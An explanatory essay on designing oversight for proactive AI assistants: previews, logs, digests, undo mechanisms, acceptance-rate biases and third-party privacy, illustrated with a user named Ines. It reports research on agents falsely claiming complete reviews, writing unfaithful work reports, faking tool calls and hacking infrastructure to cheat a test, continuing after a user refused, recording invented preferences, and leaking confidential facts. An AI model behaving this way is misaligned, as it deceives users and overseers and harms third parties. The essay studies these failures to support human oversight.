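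Yocco suggests that users should accept more than 85% of previews without changes. This is a designer's rule of thumb, and a product could meet it because people tap "proceed" without reading. Yocco also suggests measuring whether test users can list the plan's steps ten seconds after the preview disappears, which is more informative.

An agent may also depart from the plan it has shown. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had announced. The software should therefore store the exact text and address Ines approves and send only that text to that address. Before changing either, the assistant should show her a new preview.

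A live view lets the user watch the agent's screen and step in. It suits long tasks where an early mistake spoils everything that follows, such as searching the clinic's website for another appointment. But eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do other things while the agent worked. An agent that starts on its own will often start when nobody is watching, so a live view can't be the only form of disclosure.

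After acting, the agent can notify the user immediately, include the action in a periodic digest or just record it in a log. A digest can also collect feedback. At the end of an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants reviewed a list of the actions the assistant had carried out and marked each one "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure." The last option is worth copying because without it a developer could mistake uncertainty for approval.

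| Form | Actions it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Hard to reverse, expensive or outside any standing permission | Canceling the dental appointment |
| Live view | Long tasks that the user may want to steer | Searching the clinic's website for another slot |
| Immediate notice | Permitted actions that affect other people | Offering Tom Friday at three |
| Digest | Small changes that are easy to reverse | Marking Friday at three as provisionally busy |
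| Log | Everything, in case of a later question | All of the above |

### When the agent reads but does nothing

Of these forms, only the log covers an agent that reads someone's data and then stays silent. If one of OpenAI's dots searches Ines's mailbox overnight and finds nothing worth suggesting, it has no action to report, even though it has gone through her messages.

A weekly summary would be more practical than a notice every time an agent read something, which would overwhelm people. The summary might read, "Read 340 emails and 12 documents, made two suggestions, and kept five facts about you." Ines could open the list of facts and delete any she didn't want the assistant to use. The assistant should tell her separately the first time it reads a new source. The summary should also name sources it reaches indirectly, such as Signal messages that appear in notifications.

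A detailed record of what an agent reads can itself expose private information. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* warns that ChatGPT's Computer History stores its log in a freely readable text file. Kaspersky sells security software and benefits when people worry about this, but the concern is reasonable, because anyone who obtains the file can see what the user did that day. A record of what Ines's assistant reads should therefore list the source, time and purpose, without copying the messages.

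### The software's record and the agent's explanation

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish the plan and final report, which the agent writes, from the log, which the surrounding software updates each time the agent uses a tool. In Ines's account, the software can fill in the trigger, the data read, the action and the permission, but only part of the inferred intent. It can store the probability the assistant acted on, but the language model writes the explanation and can invent it, as Muse apparently did when Aten asked how it had seen his messages. The account should mark the inferred intent as the assistant's own explanation.

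The log can show that an email left Ines's account, but not that she wanted to send it, and it covers only the tools that the software monitors. The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into an incident where agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

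### How accurate agents' reports are

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose software keeps detailed logs that researchers can compare with the agents' reports.

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The files fit within every model's working memory, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs:

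- 52.8% of the reports falsely claimed a complete review.
- 27.5% didn't mention the gap.
- 19.6% admitted it.

The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32%.

The researchers designed the tasks to require thoroughness, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates don't apply to sending one email. They are more relevant to an assistant that reports "I checked your messages and nothing needs your attention." Ines can't tell from that report whether the assistant read all 60 messages or only 20.

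Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful but doesn't reliably check the work behind them. They note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and reduced such claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models, released later, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Reports from ordinary work are more accurate, but still far from reliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case,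 an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done." The equivalent for Ines would be a report of "Meeting moved to Friday" when Tom hasn't answered.

After a user challenged the agent, sorting out such a mistake took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, though the median was 5.6 minutes.

Reports also leave out many of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions from the same collection of programming conversations and found that the average final report mentioned about one in 11 actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so most omissions were unavoidable. Ines doesn't need to hear about every calendar lookup, as long as the report includes the email to Tom.

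The researchers also found that when agents followed their plans, their reports tended to match what they had done, but the further they departed from a plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead. This suggests that an assistant's own summary may be least informative when the assistant has done something unexpected. It doesn't establish that the reports were false, because the researchers compared only broad types of action, such as reading or writing.

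Researchers can more easily check whether an agent opened a file than why it chose an action. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' explanations left out what had influenced their answers, but their own test doesn't cover stated reasons. A tester can check a stated reason by changing the circumstance it refers to. If Ines's assistant says it offered Friday because she keeps Thursday free for appointments, the tester can remove the appointment and run the case again. If the assistant still offers Friday, its explanation was probably incomplete.

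### Whether people catch the mistakes

Even an accurate record helps only if people can use it to find the agent's errors. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked claims to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

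The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than they had been with the original display. A neat account of an agent's work may therefore lead people to trust that work more than they should.

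Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when nothing signals an error. They had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. When the faulty code passed those checks, participants found and fixed the problem in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

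Participants readily noticed faults when the checks failed, but their vigilance may not have lasted. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last group had six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. More experienced Python programmers did better than others, but people who often used AI agents did not.

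Other studies have found larger benefits from better displays. Eight participants answered 93% of questions about an agent's work correctly with *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long-running agents, and 80% with an existing dashboard. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 participants understood coding agents' activity and located errors better with a visual display than with the original logs. But the researchers told participants what to look for, while Ines would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

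Raw logs can also confuse people who do read them. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a participant who mistook text about a web page's structure for the agent's reasoning, and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done.

The people in these studies needed skill to find faults in a program, but Ines already knows whether she wanted to offer Friday to Tom. A short, plain account should therefore work better for personal decisions like hers than for code, provided she reads it.

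### Too much to read

Ines may not read the log. An assistant that takes 40 steps a day adds 280 entries a week, and people already tire of approval prompts. If each entry comes with a notification, she will probably mute them all, including the one about her dental appointment. The developer can still say it told her everything. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that describing every step can create "an illusion of accountability."

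The best reply is to rank accounts of the agent's actions by how much each action matters, so that Ines gets a few immediate notices and a short digest, and the rest stays in the log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends letting people review a completed batch of related actions together. The email to Tom and the provisional calendar entry could then appear as one item.

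But the assistant shouldn't rank its actions by importance alone, because the belief that causes a mistake can also make the mistake look unimportant. An assistant that wrongly concludes Ines no longer needs her dentist appointment will rate cancelling it as minor. The software can instead rank actions by facts it can check, such as whether a step contacted another person, spent money, deleted something or used a new source of data.

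Some harmful steps will still rank low, so the digest should include a few low-ranked steps chosen at random. Suppose that each week 270 of the assistant's 280 steps rank low, and ten of those repeat the same mistake. If Ines reads five of the 270 at random each week, she has about a 17% chance of seeing the mistake in the first week and a 90% chance within 12 weeks. That is too slow for a canceled appointment, but acceptable for a recurring error in how the assistant files her receipts.

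Software can do some of the reading too. Yang, He and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim in an agent's report with the log. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers just asked it to find such claims. Such a checker could stop "Meeting moved to Friday" from reaching Ines when the log contains only an unanswered offer. It couldn't tell whether she had wanted to make the offer, so she would still need to check that line herself.

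## Undoing actions and learning from corrections

Suppose Ines does spot a mistake. The assistant has told Tom that Thursday at three is fine and added the meeting to her calendar, and it is about to cancel her dental appointment or has just done so. She can correct this in four ways, and each leaves something unfixed:

| Correction | What Ines does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the assistant before it submits the clinic's cancellation form | Tom still expects her on Thursday |
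| Undo | Deletes the calendar entry, and takes back the dental slot if it is still free | Nothing, if nobody has acted on the change |
| Compensate | Apologizes to Tom and offers Friday, or joins the clinic's waiting list | Tom has two contradictory emails, and she may wait weeks for a dentist |
| Change future behavior | Tells the assistant never to change medical appointments | This week's mess |

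Stopping an assistant partway through a job can make things worse, as when it leaves Ines with two commitments at the same time. An assistant should therefore leave the steps it can't undo until last. The stop command also has to halt the software that runs the assistant's tools, not just send a message to the model. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, includes a category of failures in which the agent went ahead after the user refused.

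People also disagree about what a good repair looks like. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between plans for cleaning up after an agent's mistake. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. But when two people rated the same pair, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ines may only want her appointment back at once, so the assistant should check with her before starting a larger cleanup.

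### How software makes actions reversible

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting an agent act first and having a person check afterward. They argue that people often find a result easier to judge than a plan. Their prototype carries out the actions a language model proposes, and the user then keeps or reverses them. They accept that for some tasks, such as an audit report, one might prefer to check the process.

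The simplest way to make an action reversible is to delay its outside effects. A reply in Ines's drafts is easy to delete because Tom hasn't seen it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates drafts as fully reversible, messages to outsiders as hard to reverse and payments as irreversible. Delayed sending keeps an email a draft for longer, but a fixed delay works only if the user looks in time. Holding an email for an hour doesn't help Ines if she is on a building site until four. It would be better for the assistant to hold the email until she has seen the notice, or until Tom can't wait any longer.

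Software can also save the previous state before it changes anything. Patil and colleagues use Git, a program that keeps old versions of files, and can leave a database change provisional until the user accepts it. The copy has to exist beforehand because nobody can rebuild a deleted database from the command that deleted it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore splits every tool into three parts, which save whatever a reversal would need, make the change, and reverse it. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median of about four milliseconds to roll back an agent's changes to a computer's own files.

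However, restoring an old copy can destroy newer work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved version. This erased the later edit in all eight cases. A method that removed only the agent's change preserved the other person's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a human when they were on the same line. If Ines restored Monday's calendar, she could likewise lose a site visit she added on Tuesday.

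A third method pairs each operation with its reverse, such as adding and deleting a calendar entry. In GoEX, developers can supply the pairs, or a language model can write the reverse operation and test it on a small copy. "Delete message" reverses "send message" only if the software can identify which messages to delete, and how many. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that, if it can't find a way to compensate for a tool's side effects, assumes the tool has none. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown tool as irreversible, which is much safer for anything that might send an email.

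Some reversals depend on the outside service. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services offer their own undo commands and state the conditions, such as a deadline. After a cancellation, the clinic's website could display "You can restore this appointment until 11:30." Ines's assistant can't guarantee this itself, however much it improves, because only the clinic can hold the slot.

When an action can't be undone, developers can limit the possible damage. Patil and colleagues suggest letting an agent read email but not send it, or blocking its access to the user's bank. GoEX selects which passwords and keys to release by searching the user's request for the names of services. A proactive agent often has no request to search, so the limits have to come from its permission record.

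### How well rollback works

Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and the count includes systems that can reverse only their own stored memories.

Many of the tools that agents use may make changes that can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi cataloged 536 tools, of which 203 change something, and labeled 115 of those (57%) irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI suggestions, he agreed with only half of them. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, he rated the tool as harder to reverse than the draft label did. The catalog also doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

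A developer could block every action that can't be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Its software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, and refuses the action if any step is too doubtful. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The largest gains were for weaker models on the airline tasks, while the strongest model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. A competent agent often has good reason to take an irreversible action, so a blanket ban also blocks correct actions. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the ban may still have been worthwhile in some cases where scores fell.

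Agents are also poor at repairing their own mistakes. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared the same tasks with and without a fault in which an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost. Without the fault, two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks. With it, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply retried repeated the outside effect in 53% of trials, for example by charging a subscription twice. Services that recognized a repeated request by its identifier had no duplicates. If Ines presses stop while the clinic's website is loading, the assistant should first check whether the appointment still exists.

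*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested recovery from errors that agents had made themselves. The researchers saved 129 situations immediately after an error and had 12 models continue from there. A complete recovery meant fixing the error, finishing the task and, if there was a user, telling them about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, managed this in 16% of its runs without guidance and 27% with guidance on the repair. Some errors could not be fixed, but even where the researchers had found a fix in advance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered in only 54% of runs with guidance. On the customer service tasks, it told the user about the error in 74% of runs without guidance, while no other model did so in more than 6%.

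These results favor building undo into the surrounding software, because a model that has made a mistake often doesn't notice it. They also show that later repair has limits, since in all nine cases where Dokme and colleagues could identify the exact moment a fix became impossible, that moment was the mistaken action itself.

### What has no undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: the software must have a full record of that state, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A saved copy of Ines's appointment meets only the first condition, since the clinic controls its own bookings and may already have given the slot to someone else.

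Disclosed information can never meet the third condition. If the assistant emails Tom that Ines has a dental problem, deleting the email doesn't make him forget it. Ines can correct a message Tom has already read, but he may still think she is disorganized. And if Tom has turned down other work because the assistant promised him Thursday, a second email doesn't bring that work back, just as Muse's apology to the keyboard buyer didn't undo the wasted trip.

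Some actions can be undone at first but not later. Suppose canceled slots at the clinic stay free for three hours on average, with a constant chance that someone takes them. Ines then has an 85% chance of getting hers back after half an hour, but only a 10% chance after seven hours. An undo button that looks the same at both times would mislead her. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a better design, where the undo screen previews what it will restore and marks the effects it can't reverse.

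### Can undo replace consent?

If undo were good enough, a developer might see no need to ask first. The assistant could do whatever it thought Ines wanted, and she would reverse the rest. This argument has three premises:

1. Ines will notice what the assistant has done.
2. Reversing it will restore everything that matters.
3. Acting on her behalf without asking isn't a wrong in itself.

One argument for the first premise is that software can detect every email, purchase and booking that passes through it, report each one immediately, and keep the undo option open until she has looked. She may also judge a finished calendar more accurately than a description of a proposed one. Patil and colleagues make the same point about the cake.

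But people miss things, just as the programmers overlooked most of the hidden faults in their code. If Ines overlooks a question, the assistant does nothing, but if it acts first and she overlooks the undo notice, the action stands. Suppose the assistant takes 20 reversible actions a week, two of them unwanted, and she notices and undoes 60% of the unwanted ones. About 40 unwanted changes a year would remain, and the developer could count her silence on each as satisfaction.

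The second premise is true of some actions. If nobody else has seen or changed a calendar entry, deleting it restores the calendar exactly. Services could make many more actions reversible. The clinic, for example, could hold canceled slots for an hour. However, the actions for which consent matters most tend to involve other people and so fail the third condition for exact restoration. Even a perfect reversal takes some of Ines's time and attention. If checking and reversing an action takes her two minutes and answering a question takes ten seconds, undo saves her time only if fewer than about one action in 12 is unwanted, and that assumes checking the wanted ones takes no time.

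The third premise is the most contested. Its defenders can say that undo protects what matters in consent, because Ines still makes the final decision. If she can cancel any decision without losing anything, the assistant has spared her a question without taking the decision from her. This argument is easiest to accept for the provisional calendar entry.

However, a hotel cleaner who tries on a guest's coat and hangs it back exactly as it was has still done something wrong, even if the guest never finds out, because the guest was entitled to decide who wears it. Similarly, an assistant that reads Ines's messages to her sister can delete its notes, but it has still read the messages. Being able to reverse the assistant's decisions also gives Ines less control than making them herself, because she has to monitor the assistant and object in time. If she objects too late, or feels awkward about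 reversing a promise to a client, she is left with a choice she didn't make.

The argument therefore fails for messages, purchases, private data and anything else that affects more than Ines's own accounts. It is plausible for small changes within them, but she can more simply give standing permission for those: "Put provisional meetings in my calendar, and I'll delete the ones I don't want." Because she has agreed, nobody has to decide whether acting without asking would have wronged her. If actions are easy to undo, she has good reason to grant broad permission, and the assistant has good reason to act within it even when it is less sure that she wants the action. Waghmare and Sufi likewise say that reversibility doesn't replace authorization.

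### Why acceptance rates mislead

The assistant should do better after a correction. It learns mostly from how Ines responds, and she responds mainly when it acts.

Suppose that on 100 occasions the assistant could have helped with her correspondence. It acted on 20 of them and stayed silent on the rest:

| | Ines wanted help | She didn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant acted | 18 | 2 | 20 |
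| Assistant stayed silent | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The developer can see that she welcomed 18 of the 20 actions, an acceptance rate of 90%. But she wanted help on 48 occasions and got it on only 18, or 37.5%. The 30 missed occasions don't appear in the data, because she couldn't respond to help she wasn't offered. Statisticians call this kind of selective feedback the apple tasting problem, because a taster learns nothing about untasted apples. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) applies it to agents deciding which facts about a user to remember, since an agent that discards a fact can't learn whether it would have been useful.

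Training on acceptance alone can make matters worse. If the assistant acts only on the ten occasions when it is surest, and all ten actions are welcome, acceptance rises to 100%, but she gets help on only 21% of the occasions when she wanted it. A version that acts more often might act on 60 occasions and be welcome on 40. Its acceptance rate is only 67%, but it helps on 83% of the occasions when she wanted help. Compared with the original, it adds 22 welcome actions and 18 unwelcome ones, so it is better if an unwelcome action does less than about 1.2 times as much harm as a welcome one does good. This condition probably holds for suggestions but probably not for emails to clients.

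Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deep Personalization* that an agent trained only on accepted and rejected help may step in less and less. Their assistant, Coco, which observes the user's computer screen, therefore also reviews the times it stayed silent. It looks for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating an operation, getting stuck or asking an AI a little later. When it finds them, it treats the silence as a mistake and adjusts its instructions.

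In tests with simulated users, this raised the share of needs that one small model caught from 17% to 49%, but its false alarms rose from 5% to 25%. Ten people then used Coco for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On the first day, six received no suggestions they found helpful, but all six did later. The score counts a miss only when someone asked Coco for help directly, so it leaves out needs that users never mentioned. All ten used the version that learns, so some of the improvement may have come from users adapting to Coco.

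A more direct remedy is for the assistant to show Ines ten of its 80 silences, chosen at random, and ask whether she would have liked help each time. She would probably say yes to about four, which would suggest around 30 missed occasions, although an estimate from a sample of ten could easily be off by half. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) reports that all 16 participants in a study found it useful to see when an assistant had chosen to stay silent. Before they could see this, some couldn't tell whether it had made a decision or just hadn't acted yet.

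The assistant can also experiment by occasionally helping when it would normally stay silent. Tang and colleagues accept this only where it is ethical and safe, so the assistant should experiment with tasks like drafts rather than dental appointments.

### What a rejection means

Suppose Ines deletes the assistant's draft reply to Tom, a client. She may have called him already, disliked the wording, or wanted to reply on Monday. She may prefer to write to Tom herself, or she may never want drafts at all. If the assistant wrongly assumes she never wants drafts, it will stop offering something she usually likes.

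A simple calculation shows how much one rejection should count. Suppose the assistant starts with a 10% belief that Ines dislikes all drafts and would delete every one. If she instead likes them, she still deletes one in five for some passing reason. After one deletion, the probability that she dislikes all drafts is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36%. It rises to 74% after two deletions in a row and 93% after three. The assistant therefore has reason to be more careful after one deletion and, after three, to ask her whether it should stop.

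Ignoring a suggestion is even weaker evidence that the user didn't want it. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), simulated users could accept a proposal, reject it, or put it aside to find out more. For example, a user who has seen only the first line of an email may want to read the rest before agreeing to a meeting. The simulated users accepted 72% of Claude's proposals and rejected only 8%. Counting the other 20% as refusals would make the proposals look much less welcome than they were, because some had only come too early.

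An assistant can also learn from rejections. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models a user who resists large changes. In its worked example, the assistant learns most about that resistance from proposals the user will probably reject. An assistant designed to learn quickly may therefore make unwelcome suggestions, which is another argument for a fixed limit on interruptions.

Edits contain more information than a yes or no, but they mix lasting preferences with passing facts. If Ines changes "Best regards" to "Thanks" and Friday to Monday in a drafted email, the first change probably reflects her taste and the second her plans for this week. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that learns only format and style from edits to emails, and ignores changes to content such as dates. The assistant records changes to its plans separately, along with the stage of the work at which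 the user made them.

### When silence becomes a preference

An assistant can also record approval that the user never gave. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user never took up the suggestion, but the assistant's memory listed it as her preference and noted that she had chosen such a book. When she later asked for another audiobook, all four agents in the test followed the invented preference without checking, and one explained that it was acting "per your preference."

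The same could happen with Ines's calendar. If the assistant suggests Friday afternoons for client meetings and she doesn't reply, it should record "suggested, no answer" in its memory. Storing "prefers Fridays" would treat its own suggestion as evidence of her preference.

Assistants can also apply a user's real preferences too broadly. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether assistants apply a preference only in the setting where the user stated it. Assistants that stored their memory in files applied it in a different setting in 26.9% of the paired cases. For example, one user asked for one task at a time in a personal conversation, and the assistant saved this as a general rule that also covered work.

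### Making a correction last

An assistant may store a correction accurately and still not act on it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took corrections from real sessions with coding agents and tested six models on later tasks where the same preferences applied. With no record of the corrections, the models followed 32% of the preferences. A standard memory system raised this to 42.5%, and putting all the rules in front of the model raised it to 55%. Recording where each rule applied and adding a check during the work raised it to 70%. Some models had repeated a rule in their plan and then broken it.

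The TellOnce system writes such rules from what users say. It doesn't keep instructions meant for a single task, and it leaves unclear rules inactive. In tests with simulated users, it broke fewer preferences than four alternatives did with all three models, though with GPT-5.6 Sol it still broke 39% of them on one of the two sets of tasks.

For Ines's dental appointment, 70% compliance would be far too low. "Never change a medical appointment" belongs in her permission record, where software can block the cancellation regardless of what is in the model's memory. The assistant shouldn't add that rule itself, because undoing one cancellation doesn't change her permissions. It can stop canceling appointments for now and ask, "Should I leave all medical appointments alone, or just this one?"

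## People who never agreed to the agent

Ines can give her assistant permission, check what it did and undo some of it. The assistant also reads texts from her friend Nadia, who can do none of these things. Consent waives only a person's own rights, so Ines can give up her own objection to the assistant reading their messages, but not Nadia's. Ines's inbox contains mostly other people's words, her calendar lists the people she meets, and a microphone in her kitchen picks up whoever is at the table.

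These third parties can have different complaints. People whose data the agent reads may lose control over who knows something about them. People it contacts may spend time answering software they mistake for a friend. People who rely on what it arranges may lose money or time if the plan falls through. Tom could have all these complaints, since the assistant reads his email, replies to him and may lead him to turn down other work. Sood reported that the keyboard buyer came to Robb's building and waited. The buyer had relied on what Muse had told them.

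*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that are built around one person but involve others, and identifies 118 risks. Researchers had built or tested responses to 32 of these risks and had only proposed responses to another 70, leaving 16 with none.

### Privacy as contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out an influential account of privacy called contextual integrity. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

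*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence." A flow respects contextual integrity only if all five fit the norms of the setting. Under this account, not every flow requires consent. For example, Ines can give Nadia's address to a florist without asking her, because friends ordinarily do that.

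Suppose Nadia texts Ines, "Nothing big for my 40th, please. I've stopped drinking and haven't told the others." The assistant reads this and starts planning a birthday dinner. It could use the text in several ways:

| What the assistant does | What changes | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests to Ines a café known for its cakes | Software has read the text, but no other person learns anything | Probably |
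| Books a table for nine and asks for good alcohol-free drinks | The café learns a preference of an unnamed group | Probably |
| Tells eight friends that the dinner is alcohol-free because Nadia has stopped drinking | New people learn it, against her wishes | No |
| Brings it up months later, when Ines is deciding whether to recommend Nadia for a job | A confidence between friends affects Nadia's work | No |

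Ines's permission doesn't distinguish between these uses. She may have allowed the assistant to read her texts and send invitations, and messaging the eight friends takes only those two steps.

The theory gives the least guidance on the first use, because people haven't settled what they expect when software reads a friend's texts. A defender of the assistant could compare it to spam filters, which have scanned private email for decades with few objections from senders, but a spam filter doesn't compile what it learns about the sender. Surveys of which information flows people find appropriate are reasonable evidence of a shared norm, though they wouldn't override Nadia's request to keep something quiet.

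### What Muse keeps about people who don't use it

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analyzed the agent's internal instructions and found that every hour Muse updates pages about its user and the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails, including people who have never used Muse. The pages record how the user met each person, their shared interests and disputes, and "tensions and alliances" in the group.

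Meta didn't dispute the findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share." Meta says it doesn't pass this data to its advertising system or to other users' agents, but that it does use lessons from the conversations, with identifying details removed, to improve Muse. Users can open the files and tell Muse to forget things.

All of these controls belong to the user. If five of Nadia's friends use Muse, there may be five pages about her, and she can't read or correct any of them through the product. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reports that there is no way to opt out. Nadia chose to share information about herself with Ines, not with Muse.

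The pages also pose a risk because they combine sources. Chen and colleagues describe research in which agents drew sensitive conclusions about people by piecing together traces from someone else's messages, calendar and documents. Nadia may have told Ines about a doctor's appointment in one text and canceled a ski trip in another. Neither text reveals much alone, but together they may suggest an illness or a pregnancy.

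### Tests of whether agents keep confidences

Early language models often revealed private information in inappropriate settings. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4 did so 39% of the time. That test mostly examined what a model would say, while more recent ones give an agent real tools and check what it sends. AgentDAM, from 2025, tests whether web agents use or disclose private information that their task doesn't need.

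*CI-Work* (2026) simulates office work. Each case normally mixes four facts that the recipient needs with four sensitive ones that the agent should leave out. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Models that passed on more necessary facts also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40. An agent can avoid leaks by saying very little, so a test has to measure both what the agent leaks and how many of the necessary facts it passes on.

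*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and a calendar. In one task, a recruiter asks an agent to send a manager an update on a job candidate. The agent finds a background check among the files and includes it, although the manager doesn't need it. The researchers had a language model judge each private fact from the viewpoints of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They classed a fact as protected only if the model judged that sharing it would be wrong from all three viewpoints, and they checked the result against a relevant privacy law. The agent could always finish the task without the protected facts.

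Guo and colleagues ran each task five times with 12 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model and software | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1 | 32.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4 | 36.9 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7 | 43.6 | 58.0 |
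| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8 | 49.4 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4 | 79.3 | 96.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0 | 94.4 | 98.2 |

These are not everyday rates, because the researchers worded the instructions to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. They also kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. Comparisons between the rates are more informative. All the agents completed nearly all the tasks, so skill at the work doesn't explain the differences in discretion. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in one piece of software than in another, so a buyer can't judge how discreet a product will be from the model's score alone.

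The agents protected facts that look sensitive much better than facts that are sensitive only in context. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. An agent could easily mistake Nadia's drinking for a personal preference, which would make the agent more likely to leak it.

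Group conversations make this harder because a message has to suit everyone who will see it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a study in which assistants acting for one user leaked substantially more information in groups. People in a group may also misunderstand what the agent remembers. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, an agent in a friends' group chat that also exchanged private messages. Members pictured something like an ordinary chatbot, and the paper concludes that simple permission prompts couldn't correct this. Even if every member had agreed to such a prompt, their consent would have been poorly informed.

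Loyal Agents cites 2026 work in which training that rewarded a model for following the norms of each setting substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures without making the model worse at its tasks. But Chen and colleagues found studies in which assistants withheld information they could properly have shared. Withholding too much could also harm people, for example if an assistant didn't tell a restaurant about a guest's nut allergy.

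### When an agent's bargain binds its user

For people who rely on an agent's arrangements, it matters whether the user has to honor them. The main U.S. law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

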